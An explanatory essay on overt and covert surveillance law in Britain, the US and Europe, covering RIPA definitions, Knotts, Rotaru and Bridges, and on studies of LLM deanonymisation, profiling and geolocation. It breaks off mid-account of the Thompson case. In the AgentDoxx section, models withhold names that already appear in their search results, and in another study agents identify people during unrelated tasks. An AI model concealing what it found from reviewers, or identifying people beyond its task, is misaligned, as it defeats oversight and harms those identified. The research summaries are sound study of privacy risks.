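# Overt and covert surveillance law in the age of cheap AI analysis

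## What overt and covert mean in surveillance law

Surveillance law governs when public authorities may watch people, record them and keep what they learn. In many countries the rules are light for overt surveillance, which the people affected can know about, and much stricter for covert surveillance, which the watchers mean to hide. The same street camera can have elements of both. Suppose a council puts up a camera in the high street with a sign below it, and anyone walking past can see the camera and the sign. Three weeks later, a police officer searches the recordings for one man and gets a list of the times he passed, which way he was heading and who was with him. Neither he nor anyone in the street could have seen the search.

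In Britain, an overt camera ordinarily needs no surveillance authorisation. It is less clear whether searching its footage with AI needs one. That depends on definitions Parliament wrote in 2000, when searching three weeks of footage meant that somebody had to watch it.

### The British definitions

Under section 26 of the UK's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), surveillance counts as covert only when the watchers go about it in a way meant to keep the people they watch "unaware that it is or may be taking place". The Act was still in force, with amendments, in July 2026.

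That test concerns the watchers' method, so a person's ignorance does not settle whether surveillance is covert. In August 1995 a man named Peck walked down the high street in Brentwood, Essex, late at night and in despair, carrying a kitchen knife. A camera on a traffic island filmed him. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, recorded that he did not know the camera was there. RIPA came later, but on its wording his ignorance would not have made the filming covert. Because the test includes the words "or may be", a general warning that cameras operate in the area is enough to make them overt, even if nobody can tell whether one is running at a given minute.

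Covert watching does not need authorisation merely because it is covert. For most police work outside the home, the relevant category is directed surveillance. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains the elements of directed surveillance, all of which must be present, in its *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, last updated in February 2024.

The surveillance must be covert but not "intrusive". Intrusive surveillance is covert watching of anything that happens in a home or a private vehicle, by a person or device inside it, or by a device outside that consistently gives the same quality of information. The Home Office's example is a zoom lens that shows as much as a person in the room would see. Only a small number of agencies may carry out intrusive surveillance, and a Judicial Commissioner or a government minister must approve it beforehand.

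The surveillance must be for a specific investigation or operation. Plain-clothes officers who patrol a high street looking for shoplifters are on general duties and need no authorisation, even though they are hiding who they are. Officers who plan to follow one woman to find out whether she shoplifts should consider getting authorisation.

The surveillance must be likely to produce private information about somebody, whether or not that person is the target. Private information includes anything relating to a person's private or family life, even when the person is in public. Two people talking on a bus can reasonably expect that no official is taking down their conversation. The Home Office also accepts that harmless facts can reveal private information when combined. Council officers who drive past a café once to photograph its front are unlikely to need authorisation. If they keep driving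 past to work out who is there and when, they should consider getting it.

Last, the surveillance must not be an immediate response to events. The Act does not require officers on patrol to apply for authorisation when they come across something suspicious and hide behind a wall to watch, because they have no time to do so.

Where all of this holds, an authorising officer, who in a police force can be a superintendent, must believe that the surveillance is necessary on a ground listed in the Act and proportionate to its aim. Judging proportionality includes asking whether a less intrusive method would do. The police make this decision internally, without a judge. According to the government's *Guide to the Regulation of Surveillance*, outside commissioners and inspectors later audit the more than 600 public bodies that can use investigatory powers of one kind or another.

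Overt surveillance has a thinner definition than covert surveillance. The *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice*, the separate code for visible cameras in public places in England and Wales, defines it only as surveillance that needs no authority under RIPA, although the word suggests a definition based on openness.

Two examples in the covert surveillance code show how police can use the same cameras overtly or covertly. In the first, police use town-centre cameras after the event to identify people who have committed criminal damage. They need no authorisation, because the equipment was overt and nobody aimed it covertly at anyone. In the second, police hear that a man suspected of stealing from vehicles is in the town centre and decide to follow him on the cameras without his knowledge. They should consider authorisation, because they are recording one person's movements and using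 the cameras for more than general crime prevention. Surrey Police makes the same distinction in its *CCTV use of for surveillance procedure*, under which openly used cameras fall outside RIPA in normal operation but within it when officers use them for a pre-planned covert operation.

Under the British rules, surveillance through a visible camera can still be covert if the targeting is hidden. When an officer searches three weeks of recordings for one man, the search does not fit neatly into either example. It comes after the event and uses openly gathered footage, like the criminal damage inquiry, but it produces a record of where one person went, like the pursuit of the suspected thief.

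In its guidance on private information, the Home Office advises that privacy concerns are especially likely when officials analyse several records together to find a pattern of behaviour, and that this can be so even if they obtained some of the records overtly. But it says authorisation may be appropriate where the conduct "includes covert surveillance", so combining records can satisfy the private-information element without satisfying the covert element. The code's definition of surveillance covers monitoring, observing or listening to people and recording what that yields. An officer who searches last month's footage is arguably observing the people in it, but the text also supports the view that this is not surveillance.

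### Why visible watching gets lighter rules

The case for the distinction rests on several different reasons, and they do not stand or fall together.

Notice is the most obvious feature of overt surveillance. People who know about a camera can take it into account, and the Home Office expects authorities to make them aware through visible equipment, signs, published information and consultation. It does not accept token notice. A police drone that monitors someone at a demonstration is likely to be covert even if it carries the force's markings, because people on the ground may not make out a small craft at altitude, so the police have to take real steps to tell the crowd. Notice is less effective at informing people how footage will be used. "CCTV in operation" was a fairly complete description when the tapes were kept in a cupboard, but the same sign could now hang under a camera whose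 footage officers can search by face, and passers-by would not know.

Notice matters partly because it gives people a chance to avoid being watched. Pin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Public Space, and the Right to Be Ignored*, finds that several legal systems assume anyone who wants to keep something private should not do it in public. He thinks this assumption fails for automated monitoring, because passers-by supply the data without anyone approaching them or offering a choice. He cites people in the United Kingdom who were fined after trying to avoid being caught on camera. The fines are a narrow example, and many people can still avoid a single camera by taking another street, but avoidance becomes unrealistic when cameras cover the route to work, the station and the school gate. Pin adds that the burden falls unevenly, because people who take the bus live more of their lives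 in view than people with large houses and private cars.

Public accountability is probably the strongest reason for treating the two differently, since it does not depend on anyone trying to avoid being watched. Residents can see a camera, complain to a councillor about it, read the policy behind it and campaign to have it taken down. English and Welsh councils also have a legal duty to have regard to the camera code, and the government's guide for councils on the *Surveillance camera code of practice* describes a commissioner who encourages compliance, reviews operations and gives advice. People under covert surveillance cannot complain about what they do not know is happening, so prior authorisation and later inspection take the place of their complaints. The accountability argument therefore applies only to what the public knows about. To residents, a search recorded only in a police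 log is much like covert surveillance, even if they can see the camera.

The law could be relaxed about people's public movements partly because following them took so much labour, though legislators seldom spell this reason out. The police operation behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983) shows how much work it took. Minnesota officers suspected three men of making illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform that one of the men then bought. They followed the drum by car, first to one suspect's house and then in his vehicle towards Wisconsin. When the driver began making evasive manoeuvres, the officers gave up visual pursuit, and they lost the signal too. About an hour later, a monitoring device in a helicopter picked it up again at a cabin near Shell Lake. The officers watched intermittently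 for three days before they obtained a warrant and found the laboratory. A police force that has to work this hard to trace one container will not do the same to a whole town, whatever the law permits, and this protected nearly everyone. Following people now takes far less labour.

### The American line between exposed and private

*Knotts* also shows that American constitutional law depends on whether the police have carried out a search, rather than on whether their surveillance was overt or covert. The Fourth Amendment requires government searches to be reasonable, which usually means a warrant, so a court must first decide whether there was a search at all. Until 1967 the answer depended on trespass. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search because nobody had physically intruded on the defendant's property. The Court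 overruled *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where government agents had electronically listened to a man's calls from a telephone booth. It held that this was a search, even though the device did not penetrate the wall of the booth, because the agents had violated the privacy on which he justifiably relied.

The test that grew out of Katz comes from a separate opinion by Justice Harlan and has two parts. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

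Under this test, the Court held that following the beeper's signal was not a search and required no warrant. Justice Rehnquist wrote that a driver on public roads "has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements", because he shows anyone who cares to look which roads he takes, where he stops and where he ends up. The beeper only helped officers track what they could have seen with their own eyes.

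Secrecy played no part in this, although the officers tracked the suspects covertly with a transmitter hidden in a drum. Under the British code, covertly using a tracking device to monitor a vehicle's occupants may require a directed surveillance authorisation. Conversely, police who walk openly through a front door and go through the bedrooms have carried out a search under the American test. That test depends on whether the watched person kept something private, while the British one depends on whether the watchers hid.

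The officers had lost the car, and the Court admitted that without the beeper they would not have found where the drum went. It answered that a police car *could have* followed the driver the whole way. So it measured exposure by what a hypothetical observer might have seen, even though the real ones had failed. The difference matters little while such observers are scarce. With cheap machines, somebody could in principle have seen almost anything that happens outdoors, so the argument has no obvious limit.

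Knotts's lawyers warned that the government's position would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that the reality hardly suggested abuse, and that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" did occur, there would be "time enough then" to consider whether other principles should apply. It also stressed that the police had made limited use of the beeper. As far as the record showed, they did not rely on it after the drum reached the cabin. The Court has since returned to the question it left open in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States*, both about location records from mobile phones.

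### European law and public facts on file

Secrecy comes in at a different point in European human rights law. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A court applying it first decides whether the state has interfered with private life, then whether the interference was "in accordance with the law", pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Secrecy matters most at the second step, when judges examine the quality of the law.

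Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a surveillance law must be foreseeable, meaning precise enough that people can adjust their conduct to it, with advice if need be. Secret surveillance would not work if suspects could foresee a wiretap and avoid the phone, so foreseeability has an adapted meaning, according to guidance on AI in law enforcement from the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the Convention. The law must indicate clearly enough in which circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may use secret measures. Safeguards make up for what the target cannot know. For intercepting communications in criminal investigations, the law must cover at least the offences that justify it, the categories of people affected, time limits, and how officials handle, share and erase the data. A judge should preferably supervise the surveillance, and merely endorsing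 what the security services put forward does not count as supervision.

The European Court of Human Rights reasoned in *Malone* (1984), a British telephone-tapping case, that "the risks of arbitrariness are evident" when officials exercise a power in secret, because neither the individual nor the public can scrutinise what they do. It repeated this reasoning in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000).

Rotaru is more relevant here for how the Court treated public information. Aurel Rotaru, a retired lawyer, was a student when the communists took power in Romania. He wrote two letters protesting against the loss of free expression, and in 1948 a court sentenced him to a year in prison. After the regime fell, he claimed the pension credit due to victims of persecution. The interior ministry answered with a letter from the Romanian Intelligence Service, the successor to the old secret police. The letter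 summarised his studies, his politics and his dealings with the censors, and described him as a member of an extreme right-wing movement. That last entry came from a 1937 list, compiled when he was about sixteen, and referred to a science student of the same name, whereas Rotaru had studied law. The service did not admit the mistake until 1997.

The Court rejected the Romanian government's argument that none of this was private because Rotaru had gone into politics, tried to publish pamphlets and had a police record that was public information. It held that public information "can fall within the scope of private life" when authorities systematically collect it and keep it in files, especially when it concerns someone's distant past. Storing the information, using it and refusing him a chance to refute it each interfered with his private life. Romanian law also failed the quality test because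 it did not limit what kind of information the service could file, about whom, for how long or who could see it, and it provided no supervision.

But the file in *Rotaru* was secret, so the case does not separate the effect of combining public facts from the effect of hiding the result. The European Court of Human Rights went a little further in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2001). Police investigating a planned armed robbery had bugged a flat and wanted to know whose voices were on the tape. The suspects refused to give voice samples, so officers secretly recorded them at the police station, in their cells and while they were being charged. One officer started a conversation about football. The government argued that the sound of a voice is a public, external feature of a person, like a face.

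The judges reasoned that anyone walking down a street is visible to everyone there, and that a security guard watching the same scene on closed-circuit television is in a similar position. But they thought Article 8 could come into play when somebody makes a "systematic or permanent record" of what happens in public. They cited Rotaru for the proposition that security service files on an individual fall under Article 8 even if nobody used covert or intrusive methods to gather the contents. The police had made a permanent record of the voices and analyzed it to identify the speakers. The judges found that this was an interference, even though police officers had been present and listening to some of the words, and that it was also a violation because no statute governed such recordings at the time.

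The microphones were hidden, so this case does not cleanly test open collection followed by hidden analysis either. But the judges based their reasoning on the record and the analysis, and they discussed an older case, *Friedl v. Austria*, in which police had photographed a man at a public demonstration and kept the pictures on file. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, found no interference with his private life. It gave weight to the fact that the police had taken and kept the pictures as a record of the demonstration and had not used data processing to identify the people in them. That restraint was easy in the 1990s, because identifying people in a crowd was slow work. If the police ran the same photographs through face-matching software, they would lose one of the factors that had counted in their favour.

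A change of purpose can also change how the law treats an open camera. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Perry v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a robbery suspect refused to stand in an identification parade. A camera ran at all times in the police station's custody area, where officers and other suspects came and went. The police had it adjusted to get a clear picture of him, spliced the footage with clips of eleven volunteers, and showed it to witnesses, two of whom picked him out. The Court accepted that the normal use of security cameras in streets, shopping centres or police stations raises no issue under Article 8 where they serve a legitimate and foreseeable purpose. Filming Perry for the witnesses went beyond normal use. Although anyone in the custody area could have known about the camera, nobody there could have foreseen that the police would use it to get round his refusal.

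### Collection, storage, analysis and use

These cases are easier to compare if surveillance is split into four stages. Collection is obtaining the data, as when a camera films or a beeper transmits. Storage is keeping it, whether for an hour or fifty years. Analysis is anything officials or their software do with the data to learn something from it, such as searching, matching, linking or inferring. Use is acting on the result, by arresting someone, refusing a claim or showing the material to others.

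Each stage can do harm even when the others are unobjectionable. Knotts was about collection, and the American justices saw nothing wrong with it. Rotaru was harmed by the storage and use of facts that had mostly been public already. In P.G. and J.H., the analysis of the men's voices mattered even though what they said was trivial. Peck's case was about use, because he objected to the broadcast of the footage, not to the camera on the traffic island. *Case of Peck v. United Kingdom* (Voorhoof, 2003) recounts how the council gave the footage to the media to show how well its cameras worked, and how it reached television news and a BBC crime programme with his identity poorly masked.

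The European Court of Human Rights has treated the storage and later use of data as separate but connected stages. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, it held that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, regardless of any later use. But to decide whether stored information concerns private life, the Court considers how the authorities use and process the records and what results they can get from them, according to one of its factsheets. On that approach, an archive of street footage could affect private life more over time, even if no footage is added, because better software can extract more information from it.

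The sign under the high-street camera covers the first of the four stages. It might also mention storage, but it is unlikely to mention that an officer can search the archive for one face, and it will not mention when an officer has done so. Which of these stages must be visible for surveillance to count as overt?

If open collection is enough to make surveillance overt, any later search of the material is overt too, however much it reveals and however few people know such searches are possible. If people must also be told about every search, hardly any police work would qualify, because announcing each search would warn suspects. Parliament's phrase "is or may be taking place" has never required people to know when they are being watched, only that they might be. As a middle course, an authority could give the same kind of general warning about a type of analysis. How useful that warning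 would be to someone in the high street depends on how much a search can reveal about them and whether they can object to it.

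## Experiments on what analysis of public data costs and reveals

Researchers have measured how much a search of public material can reveal about a person and what it costs. The older figures cover collection, because following people used to account for most of the cost.

### The price of following someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents spend to track one person. They put an FBI agent's pay and benefits at about $50 for each hour worked. One agent can follow a target on foot for that amount, but the target may recognise the agent or slip away. Covert pursuit takes about five agents, placed around the target so that one can follow whichever way he turns. A beeper like the one in *Knotts* cuts the team to two people in one car. A GPS tracker reports its position over a network, so agents only have to fit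 and remove it. To track a mobile phone, the police can pay the phone company.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit on foot, five agents | $250 | $250 |
| Covert pursuit in five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Beeper and one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

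The essay was a response to *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court Justices held that this was a search, but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Five Justices, in two separate opinions, thought that such long monitoring in itself violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He did not say how cheap surveillance has to become before those protections are gone.

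Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. The rule fits both *Knotts* and *Jones*. Over 28 days, covert pursuit by car costs only about two and a half times as much as a beeper, so under the rule, the beeper tracking in *Knotts* was not a search. The beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, so the GPS tracking in *Jones* was a search.

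Bankston and Soltani concede that their tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on the starting point, because they compare each technique with the one before it. Two fivefold cuts in a row could both pass, although together they would make tracking 25 times cheaper. The Court in *Knotts* had also refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani respond that efficiency is welcome, and that the problem is sudden, very large gains in police power without any new legal limit. The FBI's situation after *Jones* supports their argument. The Bureau had to get warrants for about 3,000 active trackers or switch them off. Following 3,000 people covertly without trackers would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, and the FBI had 13,785.

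The estimates deliberately leave out the cost of reviewing the data afterwards, which can be most of the expense with street cameras. Three weeks of footage from one camera lasts 504 hours. An officer searching it for one man at four times normal speed needs 126 hours, which costs $6,300 at the FBI rate. The experiments of the past few years are about this review cost.

### Facts inferred from comments

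Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could work out personal facts from casual writing. They used 5,814 comments, dated 2012 to early 2016, from 520 public profiles on Reddit, a discussion site where many people write under invented names. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, home location and place of birth. Nine models then produced guesses from the same comments.

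GPT-4, the strongest model, matched the human readers on 85.5% of the attributes with its first guess and on 95.2% with one of its top three. It did best on sex, at 98%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. When one writer complained about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction on the way to work, GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After the researchers used a commercial anonymisation tool to remove names, places and dates from the comments, the model still identified location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%.

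The 85.5% measures agreement with two careful readers, who never checked their answers with the people concerned. The researchers counted only answers the readers were quite sure of, and they chose forums where personal details were likely to come up, so the experiment does not show how much an average poster reveals. The model did about as well as a diligent person, even though only the readers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The readers needed 112 hours, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

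### Names behind pseudonyms

A writer can remain anonymous even when readers know that she is a middle-aged woman in Melbourne. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could link an account under an invented name to a real name, or to another account belonging to the same person. They reported recall, the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its identifications that are right. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain has high precision and low recall.

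The first test used an agent, a model that can search the web and act on the results over many steps. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what was left. It correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

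For larger tests, the researchers used a four-stage process. A model extracts identifying details from free text, a search finds profiles with similar details, a model reasons about which of the closest candidates fits best, and a last stage scores the system's confidence so that it can drop doubtful matches. They compared this with an older method that linked anonymous film ratings, which Netflix released for a competition, to public profiles on a film website. The older method needs data in neat columns, so they adapted it to each test.

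In one test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision it found 45.1% of them, while the older method found 0.1%. In another test, the researchers split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, and the system matched only 2.8% of the pairs at 99% precision. When they instead split users' Reddit histories by time, with a year between the halves, it matched about a third at the same precision.

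The film test is the most useful for understanding aggregation. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. No single remark about a film is private, but ten together can come close to identifying the person who made them.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix data and tested the hardest case, where each person had very few ratings. Their agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. The agents also sometimes linked records to people during ordinary tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. An analyst could therefore identify someone without intending to.

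Instructions to respect privacy do not reliably stop models from identifying people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind interview transcripts. On a sample of 143, a privacy instruction cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results, which an inspector who read only the final answers would have missed.

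### Places in photographs and events in video

Accuracy in locating photographs varies widely with the pictures and the tools the model can use. On a standard set of test photographs, the system in *SpotAgent* (2026) placed 14% within a kilometre of the correct location and 40% within 25 kilometres, compared with 7% and 19% for a 2017 method. In the tests reported in *LocationAgent* (2026), a system that could search the web for images and text placed 54% within a kilometre and 82% within 25. Without those tools, it placed 2% within a kilometre and 48% within 25.

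An approximate location can also help models work out where a photograph was taken. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a reference point within six kilometres of the true location, and the two strongest models placed 51% to 53% of photographs within a kilometre. Some of these successes were easy, because when the reference point was itself within a kilometre, a model could succeed by repeating it. Still, the test resembles a police investigation, because police often know which town a suspect lives in and want to find the street.

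Human experts still locate photographs more accurately than AI models. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which uses competition rounds from a game about locating street scenes, the best of 23 models had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres, compared with 70 for human experts. Ordinary people did worse than most of the 13 models tested in *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) on personal photographs, including selfies from private settings. *GeoAgent* (2026) found a similar result, though with only six volunteers, whose average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres. Few police forces employ expert players, so ordinary people are probably the better comparison.

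Photographs often reveal where they were taken through details the photographer never noticed. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary photographs from around the world, without obvious identifiers or the hidden data that cameras attach to files. General features of a scene mostly indicated the region, while small, distinctive local details identified the precise spot.

Researchers are working on systems that would let an officer type a description and get the right clips from surveillance video. *ForeSea* (2026) concerns forensic search, and *SOVABench* (2026) concerns finding vehicles by what they are doing. *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with about 589,000 questions and answers about surveillance clips, based on human captions and written with a model's help. The eight models tested showed large gaps in performance, especially on questions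 about causes and unusual events.

Those models are now old, and the weakness matters far less for search than it would in a system that decides on its own whose behaviour is suspicious. A model does not need to work out why a man in a red coat was running to find every clip of him. If the software cuts 504 hours to forty short clips, an officer can watch them in a morning and judge what they show.

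### What it costs to profile 100,000 people

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent profile 30 consenting authors from a computer science conference, starting with only each person's name and main affiliation. Human experts doing the same job took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent's most accurate version found about 96 facts, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. It took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the experts, but an agency can run many copies at once.

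The agent also drew conclusions that appeared in no single source. A second group of 30 volunteers checked the results about themselves. One had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants, and the agent used these posts to work out the person's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how well off the person was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked. In a separate survey of 60 people, respondents rated such conclusions as more invasive than simple facts, but they disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy.

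The table uses these studies to make a rough estimate of costs for 100,000 people. It uses the FBI's figure of $50 an hour for human analysts. The two hours for naming an account holder are an assumption, because Lermen and colleagues say only that the work could take a person hours. The other times come from the experiments, and the model costs are the researchers' figures scaled up to 100,000 people.

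| Task for each person | Analyst time per person | Analysts, 100,000 people | Model, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer eight attributes from comments (Staab and colleagues) | 13 minutes | $1.1 million | $3,800 |
| Build a profile from name and affiliation (Chen and colleagues) | 18 minutes | $1.5 million | up to $300,000 |
| Name the person behind an account (Lermen and colleagues) | 2 hours (assumed) | $10 million | $100,000 to $400,000 |

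Analysts would need about 21,500 hours, or more than eight FBI working years, to infer attributes from comments. At its 2023 speed, GPT-4 would finish in under four days. It would also be about 280 times cheaper, or 110 times cheaper if human labour is priced at the $20 an hour that Staab and colleagues assumed. Both figures are far above the tenfold threshold, but that threshold belongs to a rule about tracking, and Bankston and Soltani left it to later work to decide whether the rule can apply to analysis.

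The gap is smaller for profiles built from a name and affiliation. The model costs about a fifth as much per person, which would not cross the rule's threshold, and about a thirtieth as much per fact, which would. The rule does not specify which comparison to use.

The savings also shrink if somebody checks the results. Five minutes of an analyst's time on each person would add about $417,000, more than any of the model costs in the table. The agent in Chen and colleagues' first test produced between six and seven wrong facts per person, which would leave about 670,000 wrong entries across 100,000 people if nobody checked. The table also leaves out the price of the data, which governments sometimes buy.

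### False matches when millions are searched

All these researchers needed people whose identities they could verify, and such people are easier to find than most. The Hacker News users had published links to their real names, and the conference authors had university pages and lists of publications. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may therefore be higher than it would be for the general public.

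Wen and Li's study is one of the few to test AI identification on both a convenient sample and a more realistic one. They built 822 synthetic interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models identified the people behind 47% to 48% of these interviews. They also tested 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because they had no list of true names and counted only matches that survived several rounds of checking. They warn against reading the 47% as a rate for the population.

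Recall is the less worrying problem, since a low figure only means that the system misses people. Lermen and colleagues ran their main tests on people who all had a match to find. In real use, most of the accounts an agency searches will belong to nobody it is looking for, and each of them is a chance to name the wrong person. They give a formula for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searched accounts that have a true match, T is recall, M is the rate at which the system picks the wrong person for an account that has a match, and F is the rate at which it names someone for an account that has none. When π is small, F largely determines how many of the system's identifications are wrong.

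Suppose an agency searches a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people on its list. At the 45% rate from the LinkedIn test, the system correctly identifies 450 of the 1,000 and names the wrong person for about five of the others on the list. The rates for F in this table are illustrative.

| Accounts without a match that still produce a name (F) | Wrong names | Share of all names that are right |
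|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 105 | 81% |

A system that is wrong about only one unmatched account in a hundred would thus give the agency 22 wrong names for every right one. The same arithmetic applies to a police search for a face in a large database.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that one version of their system would still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that requires F to be no higher than about one in a million. They tested 5,000 accounts without a match, so a single false name would have put F some 200 times too high. The result must therefore come from a setting at which the system named nobody for any of these accounts. That is a good performance, but no errors in 5,000 accounts is compatible with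 a true F of up to about six in 10,000, at which fewer than 2% of the names would be right. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when matches are rare.

A wrong answer also tends to name a real person. Wen and Li found that when the right person was in a model's search results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific individual in 81.6% of cases. The Romanian file on Aurel Rotaru contained that kind of mistake, an entry about another student with the same name. He could contest it only because a ministry happened to quote the file in a letter, and someone whom a model wrongly links to an account will usually get no such notice.

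## Live facial recognition in London and South Wales

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. Ten police forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). In both main court cases, the police had used it openly, with marked vans and signs, and the judges treated it as overt surveillance. The software analyses each face while the person is still in front of the camera, so one warning can cover both the camera and the analysis. That ought to make live facial recognition an easy case for the view that open surveillance deserves lighter rules.

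### From camera to officer

Police first build a watchlist from photographs of the people they are looking for, which in South Wales are mostly custody pictures. Software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's ruling on the London system, describes the next steps. A camera films a stretch of street, and the software makes a template of each face it finds and scores its similarity to every template on the watchlist. If no score passes a preset threshold, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. If a score does pass, the software sends an alert, and specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) tells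 its officers that an alert alone is not enough to arrest, search or detain anyone. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the camera footage within 31 days.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more people who are on the list. The Met used 0.6 from January 2020 to June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July 2024. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software at 0.6 and found that it wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. On London's streets between January and early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. This implies that about one passer-by in 700 set off an alert, nearly always correctly. Lermen and colleagues' warning about rare matches therefore applies less here, because wrong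 matches were much rarer than wanted people.

### Bridges and the missing rules

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over two deployments of live facial recognition in Cardiff, one in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and the other outside a defence exhibition where he was protesting in March 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judgment, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, remains the leading one on the subject.

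The parties agreed that the force had used the cameras overtly, so the judges did not have to consider whether it needed authorisation under RIPA. That left Article 8 of the European Convention, which applies to both overt and covert measures. The High Court had already held that police do not interfere with someone's private life merely by photographing them in a public place, but do interfere when they extract a template from the face, because the template identifies that person uniquely. This holds even if the software discards the template almost immediately, and even though anyone in the street could have seen the face.

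The Court of Appeal then asked how precise the rules had to be, on the principle that more intrusive measures need more precise law. It placed live facial recognition between two older cases. In the milder one, police had kept a photograph of a peace campaigner named Catt and written notes about him. In the more serious one, *S. and Marper*, they had kept fingerprints and DNA. Live facial recognition was new and automated, it scanned large numbers of people of no interest to the police, and data protection law classed the templates as sensitive.

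The rules in South Wales were not precise enough about who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. One of the force's documents allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the force relied on a document recording that it had deployed the cameras at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this described what officers had done and did not limit what they could do. Because the rules left too much to individual officers, the interference was not "in accordance with the law".

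Using the cameras overtly helped the police avoid a requirement for independent approval, though they still needed rules. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, relied on an EU ruling about the mass retention of phone and internet records, which required prior review by a court or an independent body. The Court of Appeal did not follow it, partly because that case concerned covert surveillance. Bridges's lawyers also argued that people cannot challenge a scan they never find out about. The judges answered that the force had done all it reasonably could to tell the public.

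The Court of Appeal also considered whether the two deployments were proportionate, although it did not need to after finding the rules inadequate. The High Court had thought they were, because the police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a small area, to look for particular people. The shopping-street deployment had led to two arrests. The Court of Appeal agreed that both deployments were proportionate. Bridges's lawyers wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone whose face the software had processed. The judges replied that he had complained only about the effect on himself, which was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. They accepted that counting everyone may well be right when somebody challenges a general policy.

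### Thompson, Carlo and the Met's new policy

Shaun Thompson volunteers with a group that patrols London's streets to keep young people out of trouble. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's system wrongly matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

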